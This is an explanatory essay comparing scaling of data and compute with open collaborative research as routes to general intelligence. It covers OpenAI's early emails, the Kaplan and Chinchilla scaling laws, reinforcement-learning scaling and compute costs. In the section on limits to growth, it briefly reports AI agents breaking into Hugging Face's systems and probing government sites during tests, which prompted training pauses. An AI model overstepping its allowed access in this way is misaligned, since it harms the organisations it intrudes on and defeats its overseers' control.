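# Scaling data and compute versus open collaborative research as routes to general intelligence

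## The two claims and the terms they depend on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Older programs each did one kind of task, such as playing chess. Researchers have no agreed test for general intelligence, and their forecasts of its arrival range from a few years to many decades. Two arguments about how to reach it recur in those forecasts. One concerns scale, meaning the amount of data and computing power that goes into a system. The other concerns openness, meaning whether researchers publish their findings or keep them inside the organisation that paid for the work.

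The scaling claim has two parts. The first is that neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules) will keep making qualitative jumps as developers give them more data and more compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. The second is that these jumps are enough for general intelligence, or so nearly enough that no fundamentally new idea is needed. Many people accept the first part and reject the second.

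The openness claim is that general intelligence would come sooner if researchers shared their work than if each laboratory kept its own secrets. The proposed reason is that more people could look for the missing ideas, and everyone who could use an idea would learn of it once someone found it.

The two claims are answers to different questions, so both could be right or both wrong. The first is about what produces capability, and it would be just as true or false if a single secretive laboratory did all the research. The second is about how fast people find and share methods, whatever hardware those methods need.

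### What would count as general intelligence

When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit laboratory, it described the extreme case of progress as "human performance on virtually every intellectual task", without mentioning cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used a stricter definition from a forecasting contest: roughly, AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They stressed that this bar is much higher than "expensive superhuman AGI" or a cheap system with uneven abilities. A machine could therefore meet OpenAI's description in 2035 without disproving their forecast, if it cost more to run than a person costs to hire.

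In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040. By AGI he meant systems that can automate most cognitive labour. The gap between his estimate and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure of under 1% comes partly from their different definitions and partly from method. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders broke the outcome into many necessary steps and multiplied their probabilities, which lowers the total quickly. Comparing the two dates without comparing the definitions therefore overstates how much the forecasts disagree about how AI will progress.

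Cost matters especially in this dispute because scaling means spending more money to gain ability. A system that reaches the human standard at enormous cost per answer would count as general intelligence sooner under OpenAI's description than under the contest's.

### How a language model is built and run

Most of the argument now concerns large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text. A *parameter* is one of the adjustable numbers inside such a network. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion. A *token* is the unit of text that the model reads and predicts, usually a word or a piece of one. *Training error*, or loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over a large body of text.

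*Pre-training* is the first and longest stage. The model predicts the next token across a vast collection of text, and after each batch the training program slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes what a model learns along the way, measuring its error in bits per character, where lower is better. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers it to about 5, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits, whole sentences begin to make sense. People manage about 0.7. The late reductions in error are tiny but important. For example, a model that always matches "she" to a woman's name beats one that guesses the pronoun at random by less than 0.02 bits per character.

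*Reinforcement learning* now follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the successful behaviour more likely. Patel gave the example of a model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries. If training rewards that one success, the rate may rise to ten in a hundred and then to ninety. In *Dario Amodei* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel that this stage shows the same kind of regularity as pre-training. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, scores rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points.

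Models also use compute to answer questions after training. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity to generate 100 pages of output. A developer can use far more than that on a single question, without changing the model's parameters, by letting the model write out a long chain of intermediate steps or by having it try several answers and keeping the best. "More compute" can thus mean a bigger pre-training run, more reinforcement learning or more computation per answer, and evidence that one of these improves results does not show that the others do.

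Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication. Gwern gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day, so the total is about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If a laboratory finds a method that reaches the same error with half the operations, its *effective compute* doubles even though it has bought no new chips. Such improvements are called *algorithmic progress*, and they are the main connection between the two claims, since methods are what researchers can share.

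### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 was built much like GPT-2 but was over a hundred times larger. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had trained it to do so. Gwern took this as support for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales and that they can apply fairly uniformly, they can "simply train ever larger" networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data.

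The argument is that reducing prediction error pushes a model towards something like reasoning. Human writing depends on logic, causes, motives and facts about the world. A model trained to keep lowering its error soon learns letter frequencies and grammar. After that, it can improve only on cases that require something like reasoning, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. The model doesn't have room to memorise every such case, and a general rule takes less room, so training on enough varied data should favour the rule.

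Gwern acknowledged that the argument shows a model with low enough error would have to be intelligent, but not that any affordable model would reach that error. He suggested that training might need more text than exists, or a larger model than anyone could build. The model might also keep absorbing surface facts forever, or abstraction might need an entirely different architecture.

There is a further gap, which Gwern's arithmetic makes plain. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. The one he used for GPT-3 was

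error = 2.57 × C<sup>−0.048</sup>,

with C in petaflop/s-days. Putting in 3,640 gives 1.73. A thousand times more compute gives 1.24, a fall of 28%. Asked by himself what abilities such a fall would bring, Gwern answered that he did not know, and that he knew of nobody who did. The formula covers error only. An ability that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones and not foreseeable by extrapolation from the smaller ones is an *emergent ability*, and the strong hypothesis depends on a long supply of them.

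He also described a weaker version, which he attributed to Google's laboratory DeepMind. In this version, general intelligence needs the right algorithms, which are found piece by piece, and large computers matter because they are the tool for finding them. Each piece can then be scaled up. He was an outsider inferring DeepMind's view from its behaviour, but the distinction is useful because people who hold the weaker version also want a great deal of compute.

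### Four things that "open" can mean

*Open publication* means releasing methods and findings so that anyone can use them. The GPT-3 paper is an example. OpenAI posted it publicly on 28 May 2020, according to Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, but kept the model itself on its own servers. *Open weights* means releasing the trained parameters. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but did not release its training data, so outsiders could run and adapt the model but not rebuild it.

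*Open source*, in its older sense, refers to code that anyone may read, change and pass on. One example is OpenDiLoCo (2024), listed in the *'AI hardware' directory* on Gwern's site, a framework for training across widely scattered machines that need little communication. The term is disputed for whole AI models because the code is of limited use without the data. *Open collaboration* goes further than releasing finished work, because people from different organisations build on shared code, data and results as the work proceeds. More than a thousand researchers in the BigScience project planned and trained the language model BLOOM, which they released in 2022.

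The openness claim is strongest for publication and collaboration, which share knowledge of how to build a model. Open weights can also help research by giving people without large computers a capable model to study, but they still have to guess how it was made.

### OpenAI on both sides

OpenAI's founding announcement of December 2015 promised open research. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and the organisation would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. Its funders had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years, so it was not budgeting for giant computers.

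They had already qualified the promise in private. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released in a lawsuit and by the company, includes a June 2015 email in which Sam Altman, a co-founder, expected a continuing discussion about what to open-source and what to keep back. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the announcement, the research director Ilya Sutskever wrote to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Elon Musk, the co-chair, agreed.

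He wanted to share research at first because it helped recruitment, and to stop later because an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware might use published work to build something unsafe. Neither reason concerns whether open research progresses faster.

Sutskever's change of mind about compute is easier to date. In February 2016 he told Musk that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", and that massive clusters were well worth having but played a less important role. By June 2017, in emails that OpenAI (2024) reproduced in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He argued that until recently a large cluster could only run many small experiments at once, so a university laboratory could keep up with Google. Now, he said, hundreds of processors could work on one experiment a hundred times larger, and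 the smallest cluster that could compete had grown 10 to 100 times.

A month later he combined the two ideas in an email. He wrote that OpenAI was still missing several key ideas, including how to make a system use what it knows about one thing to learn another. But judging by history, he expected someone to find the right algorithms if hardware could finish the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. He thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. This is close to Gwern's weak version, in which ideas are needed and compute is how people find them. He also predicted that robotics would be completely solved within three years, which is a reason to discount the email's dates.

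OpenAI (2024) writes in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that it realised in early 2017 that AGI would need "vast quantities of compute", and that this would take billions of dollars a year, far more than the founders thought a non-profit could raise. In a January 2018 email to Musk, the co-founder Greg Brockman mentioned in passing, "We don't encourage paper writing". OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so they are a partial record, but they were written before the dispute.

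### The four combinations

Either answer to the question about scale can be combined with either answer to the question about openness. In each of the four combinations, the arrival date of general intelligence would depend on something different.

| | Openness speeds research | Openness makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale suffices, or nearly** | Money, chips and data set the date; shared methods lower the bill | Money, chips and data set the date |
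| **New ideas are needed** | The date depends on how many people can see and extend each other's work | The date depends on who has the right people, wherever they work |

An email of 31 January 2018 comes closest to the top left. It appears in a copy of OpenAI's published emails that sdan (2024) posted on GitHub, with the sender's name blacked out by OpenAI. The sender suspected that computing power would be necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient", and added that anyone could almost immediately re-implement an advance published in a paper. The sender warned that by researching in the open, OpenAI might be helping Google "for free", because Google had the scale to use whatever it copied. Musk forwarded the email, calling it "exactly right". The email supports the view that openness spreads methods quickly, but provides less evidence about whether openness helps people find them.

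We can infer that Amodei fits the top right. He told Patel that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever new techniques matter little compared with a short list of ingredients, including raw compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training and a goal that keeps rewarding improvement. Richard Sutton later made a similar case in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". Amodei gave a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. If techniques matter little, sharing them should not change the date much, but Amodei did not draw that conclusion when he made the argument. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, was more cautious about how little techniques matter. In a remark quoted by Willison (2024), he said that after GPT-3 better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity", though possibly not for ever.

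François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles for testing machine reasoning, belongs at the bottom left because he thinks that new ideas are needed and that the turn to closed research set the field back years. Sutton agrees at least that new ideas are needed. Fortune (2025) reported that he had called large language models a "dead end".

The nearest candidate for the bottom right is Sutskever, who has since left OpenAI. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and he argued that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He is looking for new ideas at his own company, Safe Superintelligence. It had raised $3 billion, and little else was known about it, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Working in private is weak evidence of what he believes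 about openness, since a company may keep secrets for profit or safety while accepting that publication would speed up the field. His email of February 2016 is slightly more direct evidence. He wrote that powerful ideas "are produced by top people", and seven weeks earlier he had given recruitment as the reason to share.

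## How compute and data lower a model's error, and how far they can grow

### The first power laws

The measurements behind the scaling claim began in January 2020, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network that GPT-3 also uses. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and read between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When one input was scarce and the others were plentiful, the loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the scarce input multiplied the loss by the same fraction. They fitted three such laws:

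- loss = (N<sub>c</sub>/N)<sup>0.076</sup>, where N is the number of parameters
- loss = (D<sub>c</sub>/D)<sup>0.095</sup>, where D is the number of training tokens
- loss = (C<sub>c</sub>/C)<sup>0.050</sup>, where C is the compute, spent as efficiently as possible

N<sub>c</sub>, D<sub>c</sub> and C<sub>c</sub> are constants that depend on how the text is divided into tokens. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%. The network's shape mattered even less. With the number of parameters fixed, changing its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

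Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how many operations training takes. To predict one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes 6N operations per token, so for D tokens

C ≈ 6ND.

For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which agrees with Gwern's figure.

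A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. The next few large models followed this pattern. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

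### Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that large language models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance between model size and training text in three ways. They looked up the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, searched for the best model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted a single formula to all the results. Each method suggested that parameters and training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion.

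The Chinchilla experiment used Gopher's compute budget to train a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where Gopher had scored 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly by using the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the adjustments as training proceeds) for every run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and found other causes. Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the network's last layer, used too long a warm-up for small models and not tuned the optimiser to each scale. Correcting these gave excellent agreement with Chinchilla, and the schedule was not essential. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*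 (2024) traces most of the gap to Kaplan's practice of leaving out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. The two explanations differ in detail, but both support the Chinchilla balance and show that the way researchers count parameters or computation in small models can mislead them about how to train large ones.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

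L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>.

E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. It is above zero because several words could follow most sentences. A/N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from training on only D tokens for a limited number of steps. Kaplan's power laws had no E, although Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the loss must flatten out before reaching zero.

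Because the terms in L are added together, making the model bigger doesn't reduce the error caused by too little text. Minimising L while holding 6ND constant gives the best balance of N and D for a fixed amount of compute, C. The best N grows as C<sup>β/(α+β)</sup> and the best D as C<sup>α/(α+β)</sup>. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so with a hundred times the compute, the model should be ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text.

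### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The table starts with Chinchilla, and each of the next two entries has ten times as many parameters and tokens as the one before.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
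| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12 and the next lowers it by 0.06, because each one roughly halves the remaining distance to E. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. That probability rises to 16% at a loss of 1.81, and it would be 18% at E.

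Even small changes in loss like these can matter a great deal. The same formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Some of that difference may come from Chinchilla's newer optimiser and slightly different mix of text. Chinchilla also did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic. Like the formula that Gwern used, this one predicts only error, so we can't use it to predict whether the next 0.12 reduction in loss would bring better spelling of rare names or the ability to run a research project.

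### How reliable the coefficients are

The published coefficients turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, work from the research organisation Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 results from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their refit gave

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>.

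Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to overstate the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, which explained why their error margins were so narrow. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The early stop also explained why the original paper's formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The refit implies about 20, in line with Chinchilla.

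With the corrected coefficients, the two models in the example have losses of 1.97 and 1.89, so the hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The estimate of E also rises from 1.69 to 1.82, a change about as large as the whole improvement from the extra compute. So although the formula predicts the loss of a somewhat larger model well, it is a poor guide to how much improvement remains in total.

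The coefficients are hard to estimate precisely. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes a widely used method that runs an optimiser from each of 4,500 combinations of starting guesses and keeps the best result. In the refit, the estimate of B was 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, so quite different sets of coefficients can describe much the same runs. The estimated balance between model size and data is more reliable. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, introduced errors into the parameter counts and found that the main results held even when the errors were sizable.

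Extrapolating the formula is riskier. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that it fits poorly when developers train small models on far more text than Chinchilla's balance recommends, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run. In these cases, coefficients from ordinary runs overestimate the benefit of the extra text. There is also no accepted theory that predicts where the trend should end. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) states that the reason this kind of loss follows a power law "remains unclear".

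### Scaling reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have put much of their additional compute into reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Amodei as saying that pre-training was the main thing being scaled from 2020 to 2023, and that reinforcement learning was a new focus from 2024. The amounts were small at first. For its model R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour), or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training.

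That figure comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who ran the first large study of how the gains grow. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they gave it 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share it got right. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

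R(C) = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>).

R is the success rate after using compute C, and R<sub>0</sub> is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (A and B here are unrelated to those in Hoffmann's formula.) The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

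The best method had a ceiling of about 61%. This ceiling depends on details of the training. In one comparison, doing the final calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, though the model learned more slowly at first. Some methods that looked better on a small compute budget did worse on a large one, so a laboratory with only enough compute for short runs might choose the wrong method.

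A larger model helped most. Meta's Llama 4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with one sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Pre-training and reinforcement learning therefore help each other, and the approach can improve beyond the limit that one model reaches on one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues mainly tested problems of the same kind as those in training, so they left open how far the gains carry over to other work.

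The evidence for a ceiling is weak within the range of compute that most laboratories can afford. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with the simpler pattern that Amodei described to Patel, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. When extrapolated, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. For comparison, some of Kaplan's trends held over more than seven powers of ten. Choosing training settings may be easier than predicting the result, since *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in compute.

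### Ord's argument about cost

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. Letting the model use 100 times more compute per question raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training. Results for o3, the next model, were roughly consistent with this, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

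Ord then compared this with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier estimates suggested that matching such a step would take about 1,000 times more compute per question. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more. Reinforcement learning needs so much compute partly because a model learns little from each attempt. It may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score, whereas in pre-training it gets a correction on every token.

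Ord attributed the impressive early results of reinforcement learning to its low starting point. If it takes 1% of the compute that pre-training does, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In July 2025, xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a preprint of the same argument, predicts that most later gains will need longer and longer reasoning, which users would pay for every time they asked a question. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which introduces his essays on the subject, suggests that the cost of AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

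Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs last. It estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. One reason is that newer models need fewer tokens. Getting about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December. Smaller models also learn to imitate bigger ones. If the trend continued, a system that first did a job at 100 times the human cost would match the human cost in two or three years, a delay that matters only if the definition of general intelligence includes cost.

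Epoch also thinks the 10,000 figure is uncertain, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and there are few data points. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would halve the number of tenfold steps, so 10,000 would become 100 and 1,000,000 would become 1,000. The best method that Khatri and colleagues tested had more than twice the slope of a common older one. Their runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, but the comparison shows that a better method could change Ord's conclusion a lot.

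More recent results also count against the prediction that progress must mean longer thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a set of computer tasks called OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But a larger model may cost more per minute, so Ord could still be right about the cost.

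### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and many people found it disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch analyst said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first time a new GPT had used less than its predecessor. If GPT-5 had followed the earlier pattern of increases, it would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

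The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, fitted a trend to the benchmark scores of Meta's eight Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on the line or slightly above it. A trend based on eight models from another company is only a rough guide. But the result suggests that GPT-4.5 disappointed people because scaling up tenfold improves a model less than they expected, as the loss formula would predict, and not because scaling had stopped working.

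Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a business explanation. Until late 2024, developers typically spent 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New reasoning methods then made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's rough example, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the old kind. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose anyway, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

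Epoch predicted that this saving would be temporary. Once the later stage of training used as much compute as pre-training, tripling it would greatly increase total compute, so GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. That seems to have been right. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes Astra as OpenAI's largest training project so far, with pre-training on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas.

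### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Developers cannot simply buy more text, as they can other inputs. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that they would be training on roughly all public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they trained small models for longer than the Chinchilla balance recommends. Hoffmann's figures put the requirement at about 21 trillion tokens for a model with 1 trillion parameters and 216 trillion tokens for one with 10 trillion parameters.

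The loss formula also implies that running out of text would limit how far the loss could fall. With Hoffmann's coefficients and 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85. A model with 700 billion parameters and ten times the text would have a lower loss of 1.81, as the second row of the table shows. The formula applies to text that the model reads once, so it can't predict how much a second reading would help.

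Villalobos and colleagues suggested three ways around the shortage: text that models generate themselves, learning from other fields where data is plentiful, and methods that learn more from each token. Reinforcement learning is another, because the model produces its own attempts, but it needs tasks that can be marked reliably. Epoch listed the supply of such tasks as a possible limit. Machines can easily mark mathematics and programming, but judging a business plan or a new scientific theory is much harder. Reinforcement learning may therefore provide the least data for these harder-to-judge tasks, which are where general intelligence needs the most.

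The supply of chips, electricity and money can grow, but growth is expensive. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans for 400,000 GPUs for Astra's successor. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that those 400,000 GPUs would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling, the output of a large nuclear reactor. It also estimates that Astra's run cost $500 million to $1 billion, assuming 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. These estimates come from a news outlet, not from OpenAI's accounts, but they are good enough to show the scale involved.

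With the same methods and length of run, four times the chips would remove about a fifth of the loss above E. A hundred times the compute would halve that loss, but with Astra's chips and prices it would take about 10 million GPUs, 30 gigawatts and $50 billion to $100 billion. Better chips would reduce all three figures, and a longer run would need fewer chips at once. Epoch estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years, so anyone forecasting several more such increases has to explain where the power and money would come from.

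Safety also became a limit in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Growth of five times a year comes to about 6% in two weeks, so the two-week pause alone hardly changes any forecast.

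A second pause, in late September, had no end date. OpenAI said it would resume training its latest models only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Six months without growth would leave compute at a little under half of what it would otherwise have been. Companies could recover some of that afterwards, since they can keep building data centres during a pause and then start with a larger run. Repeated pauses would matter more, especially if each more capable model needed longer safety work than the last.

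### Sutskever's age of research

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said the age of scaling lasted from 2020 to 2025, after an age of research that began in 2012 and before a new one "with big computers". Part of his argument was that pre-training will eventually run out of text. He also agreed that a system with 100 times more compute would be different, but did not believe it would transform everything. He thought companies had liked scaling as a low-risk investment, because they knew more compute and data would give a better model, whereas research might give nothing.

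The loss formula fits the modest claim that a hundredfold increase in scale brings a real improvement, though a smaller one than the previous hundredfold increase did. The formula can't show whether that improvement is enough for general intelligence, because that depends on what the model can do, and the formula predicts only its loss.

Results since then make it hard to argue that progress was about to stall. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), although Epoch has since corrected the problem set. Astra also came from OpenAI's largest training run.

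But Astra doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because OpenAI changed the methods and the compute together. The company credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". A year of new methods on more than 100,000 GPUs fits the research Sutskever expected, and he never said that large computers were useless. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train Astra's design with GPT-4.5's compute, or GPT-4.5's design with Astra's.

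His main complaint was about how models learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, while a model may need an enormous number of examples to acquire a skill and can still fail on a slightly different version of it. A high score on mathematics problems doesn't refute this, because it measures the model's ability after training, not how much training it took. If he is right, more compute can keep raising scores wherever developers can supply enough examples or graded tasks, but will help least with tasks that people learn in a few attempts.

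## Whether more scale brings sudden new abilities

For scaling to lead to general intelligence, larger models must keep gaining abilities that smaller ones lacked, not just score better on tasks that models can already partly do. In 2022 the best evidence for such gains was a set of graphs in which scores stayed flat across many model sizes and then rose sharply. Researchers have argued since then about whether the models changed suddenly or only their scores did.

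### Flat scores that suddenly rise

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities, defined as those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In its graphs, scores stay near chance up to some amount of training compute, then climb well above chance.

Three-digit addition is the usual example of a sudden new ability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports a "significant jump" in arithmetic between the two largest versions of the model, and *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) gives the scores. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

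MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports results for four sizes of GPT-3. The three smaller ones scored about 25%, while the largest scored 43.9%. Gopher and Chinchilla followed the same pattern.

| Task | Models | Second-largest version | Largest version | Increase in training compute |
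|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | GPT-3 | 8% (13 billion parameters) | 80% (175 billion) | 14 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | about 25% (13 billion) | 43.9% (175 billion) | 14 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | about 25% (7 billion) | 60% (280 billion) | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | about 25% (7 billion) | 67.6% (70 billion) | 66 times |

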